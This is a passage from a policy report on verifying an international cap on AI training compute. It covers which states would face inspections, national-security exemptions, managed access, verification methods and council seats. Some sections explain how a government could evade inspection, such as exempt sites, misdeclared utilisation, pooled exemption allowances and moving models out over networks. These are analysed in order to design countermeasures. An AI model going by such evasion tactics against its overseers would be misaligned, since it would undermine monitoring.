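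Epoch AI calls several of these figures very rough, because it derived them from a promised amount of power and a guess at how efficient chips would be by then. *Nowhere to hide*, a newsletter article by powershiftchronicles, adds that targets in the Gulf have tended to slip. But the conclusion would hold even if each of the five countries built only a tenth of its largest plan, since all five would still have more than 100,000 H100-equivalents at one site.

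The UAE may pass that level first. Khazna, a subsidiary of the Emirati company G42, was due to open 200 megawatts of new capacity for Microsoft before the end of 2026, according to the same article. That capacity would hold about 140,000 to 240,000 H100-equivalents if filled with H100s or B200s, or somewhat less if the 200 megawatts include cooling. Saudi Arabia's state-backed company Humain planned to begin with 18,000 recent Nvidia chips, or about 45,000 H100-equivalents, enough to reach the middle threshold. AI Magazine (2025) reported that developers planned a site with 100,000 Nvidia chips near Narvik, Norway.

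These states would join the list as host states, without becoming frontier states. Meanwhile, the threshold would be a shrinking fraction of what frontier training requires. The first Colossus opened in August 2024 with about 100,000 H100s, and the record for a single site has since doubled about every seven months, according to Epoch AI. A threshold of 100,000 would have been close to the record in mid-2024, but it would now cover ordinary commercial data centres less than a tenth the size of the record site. Negotiators should count the states covered in the year the treaty might take effect, and again for five years later.

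### What the public data miss

By 3 December 2026 the database had grown to 99 sites and covered an estimated 46 per cent of the world's AI compute. The true share could be between 30 and 79 per cent, according to Epoch AI. Some missing sites are small, and others are large but hard to recognise. Amazon's standard buildings, for example, can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside.

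The gap is worst for China. Only three of the 86 sites in the September database were Chinese, which Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes to the limits of open sources. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the same institute's figures for China as a lower bound that reflects "the broader opacity" of Chinese computing data. Customs records can't fill the gap either, because Huawei's chips never cross a border. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that China now gets more of its AI computing power from Huawei than from Nvidia, at least by the chips' rated speed.

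Even researchers who know about a Chinese site may not publish the details. Epoch AI's older collection, *GPU clusters*, removed the names of Chinese systems and rounded their sizes to one significant figure to protect its sources. A cluster of 96,000 chips therefore appears as 100,000, and readers can't tell from the published number whether it reaches a threshold of 100,000.

Chips smuggled into China are missing from its total and may still be counted in the total of the country they passed through. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all the AI compute there. The estimate combines two methods. One starts from indictments and press investigations of diverted chips and adjusts for undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of sellers on the Chinese grey market by their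 likely sales. The methods broadly agree, giving about 530,000 and 700,000, but the uncertainty range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

If 660,000 is a third of the total, China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Horinger and Zhangbei together have about 149,000, so most of China's capacity is at sites that are on no public list. The smuggled chips alone would be enough for 66 sites of 10,000 or six of 100,000. China therefore stays on the list at any of the three thresholds, despite the doubt about Horinger, but the number of Chinese sites that inspectors should expect to visit is very uncertain.

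Malaysia is the clearest case of a country whose total may be too high. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with smuggling of more than $3 billion worth of chips. C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to China and Hong Kong. These shipments were worth only about $13.4 million in total, which suggests that outside investigators can document only a small part of the trade shipment by shipment.

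Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, according to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI cites, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at the company's sites. Nobody has publicly established where the rest went. The missing 50,000 processors are equivalent to about 111,000 H100s, because most are newer models. If they were all in one place, they would form an unlisted site above the highest of the three thresholds.

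A treaty body would have better information than this, from declarations and sales records, but it should still expect transit countries to import more chips than inspectors can find there. Such a gap doesn't show that the transit country itself has a large cluster.

### Host, owner or user

So far the count has assigned each site to the country where it is located. A treaty could also assign it to the country of the company that owns the chips, or of the developer that uses them, which would change the list of states.

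Suppose a treaty sets a threshold of 100,000 H100-equivalents, and a data centre near Abu Dhabi has 120,000. An American cloud company owns the chips, an Emirati company owns the building, and a French developer rents the whole site to train a model. The United States, the United Arab Emirates and France have all joined the treaty. The United States and China already have sites above the threshold on their own territory.

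If the duty follows territory, the UAE must admit the inspectors. The list then has three states: the United States, China and the UAE. This is the simplest rule to carry out, because the Emirati government controls the border and can order the operator to let the inspectors in. The operator also can't quickly move the site to a country with weaker rules.

If the duty follows ownership, it falls on the United States and no longer on the UAE. The American government can make its company hand over purchase records and serial numbers. But it can't give a Chinese inspector the right to enter a building in Abu Dhabi, so it would still need the UAE's consent, much as it needed the consent of five European allies for Soviet inspections under the INF Treaty. The clause should also specify that "owner" means the owner of the chips, because somebody else owns the building here, as at many rented sites.

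If the duty follows the developer's nationality, France also has an inspection duty, even if it has no large data centre of its own. France can demand the developer's code and training logs but controls neither the building nor the hardware. The duty also changes with the customer, so if a Japanese developer takes over the lease next month, Japan becomes responsible for the inspection. If four developers from different countries each rent 30,000 H100-equivalents at the same site, none of them reaches the threshold, and no state has to open the site to inspection even though its total capacity is well above the threshold.

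The same thing happens with real sites, as the next table shows. The entries for users are Epoch AI's assessments, and some are speculative.

| Site | Host state | Owner of the chips | Likely user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waltham Cross | United Kingdom | Google (US) | Google DeepMind (speculative) |
| CoreWeave Norway | Norway | CoreWeave (US) | OpenAI (US, speculative) |
| Batam | Indonesia | Oracle (US, likely) | Not known |
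| Lake Mariner | United States | Core42 (UAE) | G42 (UAE, likely) |
| Horinger | China | Huawei (China) | Not known |

With a threshold of 10,000, these five sites bring five states under the duty if it is assigned by territory, but only the United States, the UAE and China if it is assigned by ownership. The UAE is included because of a site in New York State, so an ownership rule would make it responsible for the inspection of a building in the United States. With a threshold of 100,000, an ownership rule removes the United Kingdom, because Google owns the chips at Waltham Cross.

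Ownership is even more concentrated than these sites suggest. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. That is nearly the same as the 72 per cent that went to the United States, but the two figures cover different chips, because some of the companies' chips are abroad and other owners have chips in America. An ownership rule would therefore bring the list closer to a list of frontier states at every threshold. It would also make the United States responsible for inspections at most of the world's large sites, including many that it can't open to inspectors.

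Owners can also be hard to identify. C4ADS found that Megaspeed has a web of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. Until someone identifies them, an inspectorate can't tell whether an ownership rule makes Singapore or China responsible for the company's Malaysian sites.

Public data are hardly enough to count compute by user. Epoch AI notes that most frontier developers don't own the chips they use and often keep their rental agreements secret. Its estimates of how much compute individual developers use cover five American developers and no Chinese ones, so they leave out the foreign data centres where Chinese companies train models. The smuggling estimate excludes these data centres too. If compute were assigned to the user's state, part of the compute in Malaysia would count as China's, but nobody outside the companies knows how much.

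A treaty would also need to define a developer's nationality. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is American. If the treaty based nationality on the developer's own headquarters, DeepMind's training would put the United Kingdom on the list wherever it took place. If it used the ultimate parent's nationality, as the American export rule of November 2026 does, the United Kingdom would drop off the list.

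It would be better to make the host state alone responsible for admitting inspectors, and to require the owner's state and the developer's state to supply records. For the site in Abu Dhabi, the UAE would admit the inspectors, the United States would provide the chip register, and France would obtain the training logs. The site would be counted once, under the UAE. Copying the NPT's formula of territory, jurisdiction or control would instead bind the UAE and arguably the United States, and each could wait for the other to act.

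A territorial rule is weakest when the host state hasn't joined the agreement. If a US company had chips there, the United States could only order it to remove them or stop renting them out. A negotiator should therefore check which states on the list are likely to sign, starting with hosts such as Malaysia and the UAE, where a single site can have more computing capacity than most countries.

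## National-security exemptions and managed access

A host state that signs an agreement may still refuse to open some of its data centres to inspectors, because armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI chips too. Arms control treaties have dealt with such refusals in two main ways. A national-security exemption lets a state keep certain sites, information or activities outside inspection. Managed access lets inspectors in under agreed limits, so that they can answer their question without seeing unrelated secrets. The choice matters for AI because a training run at a military site can produce the same model as one in a commercial data centre.

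### What governments would hide

A military or intelligence agency may run trained models on intercepted messages or satellite images, and the existence of that work may itself be secret. A rival could learn from the timing alone if a cluster's activity jumped a few days before each military operation.

Model weights need the tightest protection, because a thief who copies them has the whole product. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, is 140 gigabytes and fits on a memory stick. Training methods are harder to guard in one respect, because an inspector can learn them without copying anything. A specialist who reads a training script for ten minutes may remember the one idea that took a company a year to find.

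Chip designs are sensitive as well, especially where a country makes its own. Inspectors also learn where the power comes in, how the cooling works and where the guards stand. An air force could use that information to choose targets. Governments would be more nervous about revealing it under MIRI's November text, which allows attacks on data centres as a last resort.

Inspectors can do much of their work without seeing most of these secrets. For example, they can count chips without seeing weights or code. But they can't count Huawei's chips without learning how many Huawei has made, which China may well regard as a secret because it would show how well American export controls are working. When the information inspectors need is itself secret, a government has to decide whether the agreement is worth revealing it.

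### Exclude, limit or substitute

An agreement can protect secrets in three ways. It can exclude a site or activity, in which case inspectors may never learn that it exists. It can provide for managed access, which lets inspectors in but allows the host to cover screens, close some rooms or limit their instruments. Or it can impose a duty to provide other means, which allows the host to keep inspectors out of a place but requires it to give them other evidence on the same question, such as readings from a sealed power meter or the result of a test run inside the site that reports only a pass or fail.

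Suppose inspectors want to know whether a military cluster of 20,000 chips has carried out a forbidden training run. If the agreement excludes the cluster from inspection, they get no answer. Managed access lets them walk through the facility with its screens turned off, count the racks and see how the cables connect them. The host may instead offer a check that keeps inspectors outside, in which a device both sides have examined compares the cluster's workload records with its electricity use.

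### The American nuclear exclusion

The best-known exclusion is in the US Additional Protocol, which supplements the United States' voluntary 1977 safeguards agreement with the IAEA. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly next to sites that the IAEA was already inspecting. The agency's board responded in 1997 with a Model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. The United States signed its own version in 1998. According to the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004), the US version contains the full model text plus two more provisions.

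Article 1.b lets the United States exclude anything that would give inspectors access to "activities with direct national security significance", or to associated locations and information. The United States alone decides when this applies, and the government department concerned makes the decision. Excluded places don't appear in American declarations. Article 1.c allows managed access to the same activities when the United States would rather let inspectors in, for instance where civil nuclear work takes place on a military installation.

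An American statute, reproduced in OpenJurist's *Protection of National Security Information and Activities*, bars officials from declaring any current or former Defense or Energy Department site of direct national security significance, or opening it to the IAEA. The exclusion can also cover private companies. The procurement rule *National security exclusion* requires the military programme manager to carry out a security assessment if a defence contractor reports that it has something to declare. Cloud companies that host military work are also contractors, so a similar exclusion in an AI agreement could exempt parts of commercial data centres.

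The United States does not have to offer inspectors anything in return for an exclusion. Other governments tolerated this partly because the whole protocol was voluntary for a nuclear-weapon state. Many of them had urged the United States to accept the new measures, and the Senate committee considered the American signature a significant factor in their early decisions to sign. By March 2004, 81 states had signed protocols.

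The IAEA also lost very little through the exclusion. The NPT doesn't forbid the United States to make nuclear weapons, so the committee saw "little, therefore, for the IAEA to discover here". Since 1993 the agency had inspected American facilities only at Washington's request, to safeguard material that the military no longer needed.

The United States could violate an AI agreement that caps American training runs. Excluded data centres, whether American or Chinese, would be among the most likely places for a violation. A drafter who copies Article 1.b would therefore be using it in conditions very different from those that made it acceptable.

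### Letting inspectors in under limits

States without nuclear weapons have fewer rights under the Model Additional Protocol, reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). Article 7 lets a state ask for managed access to stop the spread of information useful for making weapons, to meet safety or physical protection requirements, or to protect commercial secrets, but not for national security in general. Any agreed limits must still let the IAEA do what it needs to give "credible assurance" that the location contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

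Article 5 sets different access duties for different kinds of location. At a research laboratory that handles no nuclear material, or a factory that makes enrichment equipment, a state that can't provide access must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency by other means. At places on a declared nuclear site, the state must let inspectors in, with managed access if necessary, and can't substitute other means. An AI agreement could make a similar distinction between data centres above the threshold and the offices where developers write code.

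The Chemical Weapons Convention allows every party to limit inspections to protect national security. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, describes the conditions on that right during challenge inspections. The inspected state must give as much access as it can, allowing for any constitutional limits on searches. If it gives less than full access, it must try to resolve the inspectors' concern another way, and it may not use secrecy to conceal a violation. Inspectors may record only facts that relate to the suspected violation.

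Nobody knows how well these rules would work at a real military base, because no party had requested a challenge inspection by 2021, 24 years after the Convention took effect.

The Convention lets the host remove sensitive papers, cover equipment such as computers, and log off computer systems. The Senate committee's report lists nearly identical measures in a side arrangement between the United States and the IAEA. Some of these measures would fail in a data centre, because inspectors go there to examine the computers, which are incidental in a chemical plant or a reactor. An AI agreement could let the host darken screens and cover labels, as long as inspectors can still count the chips and their monitoring devices keep running.

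The Convention's timetable is also too slow for AI inspections. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice of the location and has up to 108 hours after the team arrives in the country to provide access. In 108 hours, a site with 100,000 H100s could complete fifteen training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP. Chemicals tend to leave traces that inspectors can sample, but a finished training run may leave little except logs, which its operator controls. The Convention allows inspectors to film vehicles leaving the site, but the operator could send a model out over a network. Inspectors would need tamper-resistant records that began before anyone suspected a violation.

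Random access, another of the Convention's measures, suits data centres much better. The host lets inspectors choose a certain number of buildings, or of places inside one, and keeps the rest closed. A site with 100,000 chips in racks of 32 has 3,125 racks. If the operator has tampered with a share *p* of them, the chance that *n* randomly chosen racks include at least one of these is about

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

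If the operator has tampered with 5 per cent of the racks, inspectors who open 60 have a 95 per cent chance of opening at least one of those. If the operator has tampered with only 1 per cent, they need to open about 300 for the same chance. They must also recognise the tampering when they see it. In either case, the host can keep more than nine-tenths of the racks closed.

### How AI laws leave defence out

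The two main European texts on AI exclude defence far more broadly. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems that people sell or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a public body or a private company carries out the work. Holistic AI's *Article 2 Scope* shows that the exclusion remained after the 2026 amendments. In the Act's preamble, the Council of the European Union explains that EU members have kept sole responsibility for national security and that public international law is the better framework for military AI.

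The Act still covers systems with both military and civilian purposes, although armed forces remain free to use them for defence. It also begins to apply if somebody later uses a purely military system for civilian work. According to Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law forum, national security is hard to separate in practice from public security, which the Act covers.

The Council of Europe's convention, which the EU ratified in May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), does not require parties to apply its rules to activities related to protecting their national security interests, and it excludes national defence entirely. The explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) adds that excluded security activities must still comply with international law and respect democratic processes, and that the convention covers dual-use systems to the extent that their purposes are unrelated to security.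 Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) nevertheless calls the result a "blanket exemption".

| Text | Who may invoke the protection | What it covers | What the inspectors get instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Additional Protocol, Article 1.b | The United States | Whole sites, activities and information | Nothing |
| Model Additional Protocol, Article 7 | Any state with such a protocol | Part of what inspectors could see | Enough access for credible assurance |
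| Chemical Weapons Convention, challenge inspections | Any inspected party | Part of what inspectors could see, including for national security | As much access as possible, and other evidence |
| EU AI Act, Article 2(3) | Any public or private body | Systems used exclusively for defence or national security | No international inspections |
| Council of Europe convention, Article 3 | Any party | Activities related to national security, and all national defence | No international inspections |

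The wording of a national-security exemption can determine how much of a commercial site is closed to inspectors. Suppose a defence ministry rents 5,000 of the 100,000 chips in a data centre. An exemption limited to chips used exclusively for defence would cover only those 5,000, and the operator could move them to a separate hall. If the exemption covered every "associated" location, as the American protocol does, the government could try to close the whole building. An exemption for work merely "related to" national security might even cover a training run for a commercial model that the ministry hoped to buy.

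The European exclusions are weak precedents for an inspection treaty, because neither text depends on detecting hidden training runs. But they show that governments ask for national-security exclusions almost by habit. In UN talks on a plastics treaty, the United States' *Article 29bis General Exclusion* proposed that nothing in the treaty would prevent a party from taking measures it "considers necessary" to protect national security.

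### What one exempt site could do

A single exempt site with 100,000 H100-equivalents is enough to defeat a training cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. At 40 per cent utilisation, it would reach the cap in about seven hours. With 8-bit numbers and 50 per cent utilisation, it would take less than three hours.

The site could repeat this more than 1,200 times in a year, or complete twelve runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. Inspectors could account for every chip-hour in the rest of the country without noticing any of it. The developer could then copy the model to ordinary data centres and run it labelled as an older model. The AI Act applies to a military system once somebody uses it for civilian purposes. A similar rule would make this illegal, but inspectors would still have to recognise the model.

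El Capitan, a government supercomputer at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, simulates nuclear weapons for the US Energy Department. It has about 44,500 AMD chips, each roughly as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. It would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 16 hours if it could train a model as efficiently as a purpose-built cluster, though it may not be able to. An AI agreement with the American nuclear exclusion would let the United States leave El Capitan out of its declarations, even though the computer's ordinary work is unrelated to training frontier models.

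The harmless nature of that work is also the best argument for some protection. A government has good reason to keep foreigners away from weapons simulations. Inspectors need to know only that the machine did not spend a day running something else, so they don't need to see the simulations.

### Checks that keep the secrets

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of evidence for confidential verification, meant both to detect violations and to protect models, data and code from theft. The layers that rely on people need the least preparation but are probably weakest at military sites, where staff have security clearances and could go to prison for talking.

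For a classified cluster, power sensors combined with re-runs of sample jobs look more useful. The re-runs take place on a small trusted cluster on site, which the host and inspectors examine together before it handles any secrets. After that, only the result leaves the site.

In 2025, Baker and colleagues listed what such a system still lacked. Engineers had yet to build trusted clusters that both sides could physically secure and server enclosures that resist tampering. They also had to find or build suitable sensors. Researchers still needed tests for code and data that an operator had designed to fool a partial re-run.

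They also needed a good way to estimate how efficiently a job could have run. If an operator declares 40 per cent utilisation when the chips achieved 50, the declared work took four-fifths of the time claimed for it. At a site with 100,000 H100s, the remaining fifth is 14.4 million hidden chip-hours a month, enough for a run of about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Devices that read the traffic between chips were in a similar state. Inspectors would need both the devices and software that could confirm from the traffic that the cluster had run only the declared job. Security features inside the chips were further along, and some were already common because companies wanted them for cybersecurity. Nvidia's chips, for example, can run code in a protected area that hides the code from the machine's owner. But two rival governments would need to check that a finished chip matches its published design and has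 no backdoor, and nobody had a reliable way to do that on a large scale.

Scher and Thiergart describe two methods that would reveal less about a military site. In one, a chip proves its location by how quickly it replies. This may reveal only the chip's general area, so a government could show that its chips are still in the country without naming the base.

The other method is to slow the connections between small groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart think this would require physical access and continued monitoring but only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not see any code. It suits a military cluster that runs finished models, because answering users requires far less traffic than training does. How well it works depends on the cap. A group of 128 H100s working alone would need about seven and a half months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so the method wouldn't rule out a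 slow violation of a cap at that level. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP would take the same group more than sixty years.

Scher and Thiergart also suggest that an AI system trusted by both sides could examine a secret model and report only its conclusion. That would solve many of these problems, but both governments would first have to agree that the AI inspector was honest.

### Narrowing the exemption

Until these methods work, a drafter can limit the damage from an exemption by capping each state's exempt computing capacity. The cap must be low enough that the exempt chips could not exceed the training limit within a year. The table shows what different amounts of exempt capacity could do, again at 40 per cent utilisation.

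| Exempt capacity in H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Largest run possible in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1 year | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 8,000 | 4 days | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

Under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, each state could exempt about 80 H100-equivalents, or ten ordinary servers, which is too few to satisfy any large military. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would allow about 8,000, which may be enough for many intelligence tasks but is less than a fifth of the El Capitan supercomputer's capacity. A cap can therefore spare inspectors and governments a dispute over every small military site, but it can't replace evidence from the largest ones.

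Inspectors also need to check the cap, which they can't do if exempt sites are secret. The state could declare each site's location and total capacity but keep its contents hidden. Nuclear safeguards have a similar provision. Under paragraph 14 of the standard safeguards agreement, a non-nuclear-weapon state may withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a military use that the NPT doesn't forbid, chiefly submarine reactors. The state must keep the IAEA informed of the material's total quantity and composition and promise not to use it in nuclear weapons, but it needn't reveal classified information about the submarine. Australia and Brazil have opened talks with the IAEA about using the provision.

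The factory's sales records would show how many chips were delivered to exempt sites, and a meter on the power line would provide an outside check. An exempt site with 8,000 H100s needs about 12 megawatts for its computing equipment. That much power could supply about 14,000 H100-equivalents if the state secretly installed Nvidia's B200 chips, so the power limit should assume the most efficient chip available. If that chip is the B200, the limit for 8,000 H100-equivalents would be a little under 7 megawatts. Computing at the site would need its own meter, because a military base uses electricity for many other things.

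Some governments will refuse to disclose even the location of a secret site. A drafter could let them report only the total exempt capacity and the general area, using chips that confirm their own location. The cap on exempt capacity would then depend on a technology that a determined government can still defeat, so the cap should be set lower.

For compute above the cap, the drafter can copy the Chemical Weapons Convention's duty to provide other evidence. The agreement should specify in advance which kinds of evidence are acceptable, perhaps power records and slow network links between chips for a cluster that runs finished models, or re-runs of training on site for one that trains them. Otherwise, a government could offer a guided tour and claim to have made a reasonable effort. A government without acceptable evidence for a site could switch off and seal enough chips to bring the rest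 under the cap.

A small review panel could settle the remaining disputes, but the main difficulty is deciding how much it may review. Trade and investment treaties offer a compromise, which *Self-judging security exception clause as a kind of carte blanche* describes as partly self-judging. The state decides which measures are necessary, but a tribunal may still review whether a security interest is really at stake. Under an AI agreement, the government could likewise decide whether secrecy was necessary. The panel would decide whether the site belonged to a military or intelligence body, whether its capacity was below the cap, and whether the substitute evidence answered the inspectors' question. Panel members shouldn't be nationals of the state under review or of its accuser, a rule that the Chemical Weapons Convention already applies to challenge inspectors.

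A panel can't force a government to admit inspectors. In 2022, World Trade Organization panels ruled against American steel and aluminium tariffs, and the United States answered that they had no authority to review its national security decisions. The agreement should therefore specify the consequences of refusing an inspection. Baker and colleagues note that other parties could presume a violation when a state won't cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or that the agreement could make the refusal itself a violation. The second approach is safer where the state may have a legitimate secret, because the other parties can respond without claiming to know what is in the building.

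If negotiators can keep only one of these remedies, it should be the cap on capacity. The cap limits what a cheating government can do even when the evidence is false and the panel is powerless, provided someone can count the exempt chips.

### Who may use it

An exemption that names the United States and China makes inspection duties depend partly on status in an agreement that otherwise bases them on activity. India and the United States might both have a military cluster of 20,000 chips, but only India would have to admit inspectors. Other governments tolerate a comparable privilege for the nuclear-weapon states under the Additional Protocols, but they had already accepted two classes of state in the NPT, and the American exclusion concealed nothing that the treaty forbade the United States to do. Neither justification would apply if every party to an AI agreement had accepted the same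 cap on training.

Opening the exemption to every party removes that objection, but it also lets each government close any site it calls military. A state could then avoid inspection by placing its data centre under military command. The agreement would still have a compute threshold, but inspectors would visit only the sites that governments were willing to show them.

A cap makes an exemption for every state much less dangerous, but the form of the cap favours some states over others. If each state could exempt 1 per cent of its chips, the United States, with roughly 23 million H100-equivalents, could hide 230,000, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three hours. A country with 50,000 could hide 500, which would need about two months. A flat cap of 8,000 would let the smaller country hide a much larger share of its chips than the United States could, but no single state's allowance would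 be enough for a run well above 10²⁶ FLOP within a year.

States could still pool their allowances. If twelve friendly governments each lent a frontier state their 8,000 exempt chips, it would gain 96,000, nearly as many as there are at the single site that could break a 10²⁴ FLOP cap in a working day. The drafter can prevent this by counting exempt chips against the allowances of both the state that uses them and the state that hosts them. An American military cluster in the United Arab Emirates, for example, would then use up part of both countries' allowances, and the two governments would have to tell the inspectorate whose cluster it was.

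## Council seats, votes and benefits in return for inspection

An exemption makes inspection easier to accept for a state with secrets to protect. Negotiators can offer something in return for the remaining inspections, such as a seat on the council that runs the agreement, a veto, a say in choosing the inspectors, or a smaller share of the costs. They may also offer nothing beyond the agreement itself.

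An agreement could reasonably offer states nothing for accepting inspection beyond the right to inspect each other. Under the INF Treaty, that right was the main thing the United States and the Soviet Union got for admitting inspectors. The United States and China could make the same trade over data centres. Malaysia has a very large site but no rival whose clusters it urgently wants to check, and much of the computing there may serve foreign customers. A host state like that has a better claim to compensation than the United States or China, but much less power to demand it.

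### Four councils with reserved places

Several international organisations reserve council seats for the most important states in their field. They differ mainly in who decides which states qualify.

Under Article VI of the IAEA's Statute, the outgoing Board of Governors each year designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", which includes producing uranium. It also designates the most advanced member in any of eight world regions not represented among the ten. In practice, this has produced 13 designated seats. All the agency's members elect another 22 states for two-year terms, under regional quotas.

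The Statute doesn't define "advanced", so the governments on the Board decide which states qualify, and they have mostly chosen themselves. Mayhew's history of the Board's composition, *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (2026), quotes a 1969 American reference to "11 de facto permanent members". Egypt had argued in 1956 that states claiming superiority should have to prove it. Belgium later proposed counting installed nuclear power capacity, and Spain proposed counting generating capacity verified by the agency. A working group tested six formulas in 1988 and concluded that no single factor was enough. In the 1990s a group of experts came fairly close to agreeing on which factors should count, but not on how to weight them.

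The elected seats caused even more trouble. In 1957, 23 of the agency's 60 members sat on the Board, compared with 35 of about 180 today. In 1977, African, Middle Eastern and South Asian states asked for five more elected seats. They were still arguing for them in 1984, when the Board agreed unanimously and without discussion to add a designated seat for China.

In 1999 the membership approved a Board of 43, but the change takes effect only once two-thirds of all members accept it. According to Mayhew, 68 of the required 120 had accepted it by 2025, and the target rises as more states join. The change also requires a list assigning every member to a region, which members have not agreed on. Twelve members still belong to no regional group and so cannot stand for election.

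The International Labour Organization (ILO), founded in 1919, has a Governing Body of 56 people. Governments appoint 28 of them, and employers and workers have 14 each. Ten of the government seats belong to "Members of chief industrial importance", according to the constitutional text published by Overheid.nl (2015). The ten are Brazil, China, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

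There were eight such seats at first. Under the founding text, reproduced in the US State Department's *Chapter I.—Organisation (Art. 387 to 399)*, the Council of the League of Nations settled any dispute over who qualified. India, then a British colony, soon raised such a dispute. Gidney's *The Development Dichotomy* describes how the organisation chose its measures of industrial importance to keep politics out of the selection. The measures were relative, which favoured small, highly industrialised European countries, and India wanted the organisation to compare total size instead. According to Papers Past's *The League of Nations*, the League's Council gave India a seat in 1922. India has held one ever since, according to its Labour Ministry.

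An AI council would face the same argument. Ranking countries by total computing capacity favours the United States and China, while ranking them by capacity per person would put Norway well ahead of China.

The Governing Body now decides which states qualify, after an impartial committee considers the question. It can do this whenever it sees a need, but it left the list unchanged for decades. According to the ILO's *Report of the Chairperson of the Governing Body for the period 2025–26* (2026), it agreed in spring 2026 to make a new determination and put the decision on its agenda for that November.

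The Chemical Weapons Convention allocates seats on its Executive Council by region and chemical industry. The parties elect the Council's 41 members for two years from five regions. Each region should normally give some of its seats to the states with the most significant chemical industries, according to published international data. This applies to three of nine seats in Africa, four of nine in Asia, one of five in Eastern Europe, three of seven in Latin America and the Caribbean, and five of ten among Western and other states. The remaining seat alternates between Asia and Latin America. A regional group may also consider other factors, so a large industry doesn't guarantee a seat. Russia lost its seat in the 2023 election.

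Members of the International Civil Aviation Organization elect its 36-state council every three years. The Chicago Convention of 1944 requires them to give adequate representation to states of chief importance in air transport, to those that contribute most to air navigation facilities, and to all the main regions. It gives no figures for any of these. India has one of the world's largest aviation markets but has sat in the group for contributors to navigation facilities. Russia sought an air transport seat in 2022 and 2025 and fell a few votes short both times.

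| Council | Government seats | Seats for the most important states | Who decides | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Board | 35 | 13, including regional additions | The outgoing Board | Every year |
| ILO Governing Body | 28 | 10 | The Governing Body, after a committee's advice | When it sees a need |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 41 | 16 | Regional groups, then all parties | Every two years |
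| Civil aviation council | 36 | About 11 | All members, by vote | Every three years |

### Filling an AI council

Suppose an AI agreement has a 15-seat council. The most literal way to reward states for accepting inspection is to give out seats in proportion to inspected computing capacity. If 72 per cent of that capacity is in the United States, 10 per cent in China and 18 per cent elsewhere, the United States gets eleven seats, China gets one and the other countries share three. The United States could then win votes on its own, even those that require a two-thirds majority.

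The council could instead give one seat each to the 15 states with the most inspected capacity. Nine of these seats would go to the states that public data already show have a site above 10,000 H100-equivalents. Japan and the UAE would probably take two more. The council might have no African member.

A purely regional council would reverse this. If the UN's five regional groups got seats in proportion to their membership, Africa and Asia would have four each, Latin America and the Caribbean three, and Eastern Europe and the Western and other states two each. The United States takes part in elections in the Western group, so it would have to compete for those two seats with the United Kingdom, Germany and more than twenty others.

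A mixed council might reserve five seats for the states with the most inspected capacity and give each region two more. Based on known sites, these states would be the United States, China, Malaysia, the United Kingdom and Indonesia.

| State or region | One seat each, by rank | By region | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Seat | Competes for 2 | Seat |
| China | Seat | Competes for 4 | Seat |
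| Malaysia, Indonesia | Seat each | Compete for 4 | Seat each |
| United Kingdom | Seat | Competes for 2 | Seat |
| Norway, Australia, Germany, Switzerland | Seat each | Compete for 2 | Compete for 2 |
| Africa | Probably none | 4 | 2 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Perhaps 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Eastern Europe | Probably none | 2 | 2 |

Norway gains most from the ranking and loses most from the other two formulas. Nigeria or Kenya gains most from the regional council.

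The voting rule matters as much as the number of seats. If decisions need a two-thirds majority, ten votes pass a proposal and six block it. The nine states with known large sites can hold at most five seats on the regional council, so they can't block a proposal even by voting together. On the mixed council they can hold seven, which is enough to block a proposal but one vote short of passing one under a simple-majority rule. When the IAEA was debating a larger Board in the 1980s, Belgium argued that no reform had a chance unless it preserved this "blocking third".

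The countries holding the five reserved places would change quickly. If the UAE opens the capacity planned for 2026, it will probably displace Indonesia. Assigning chips to their owners' governments would also remove the United Kingdom.

A government could also buy enough chips to qualify for a seat. At 2025 prices, enough H100s to match Indonesia's largest known site would cost about $2.6 billion. Some governments might well pay that for a say in the world's AI rules, and an agreement meant to limit large clusters would then encourage them to build one. Requiring several years of inspection before the capacity counts toward a seat would weaken this incentive but not remove it.

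### A seat is not a veto

A seat gives a government early information, a chance to argue and one vote. The IAEA's Board decides most questions by a simple majority and the budget by a two-thirds majority. A heavily inspected state can therefore be outvoted, which is a serious drawback for a frontier state that expects a hostile majority.

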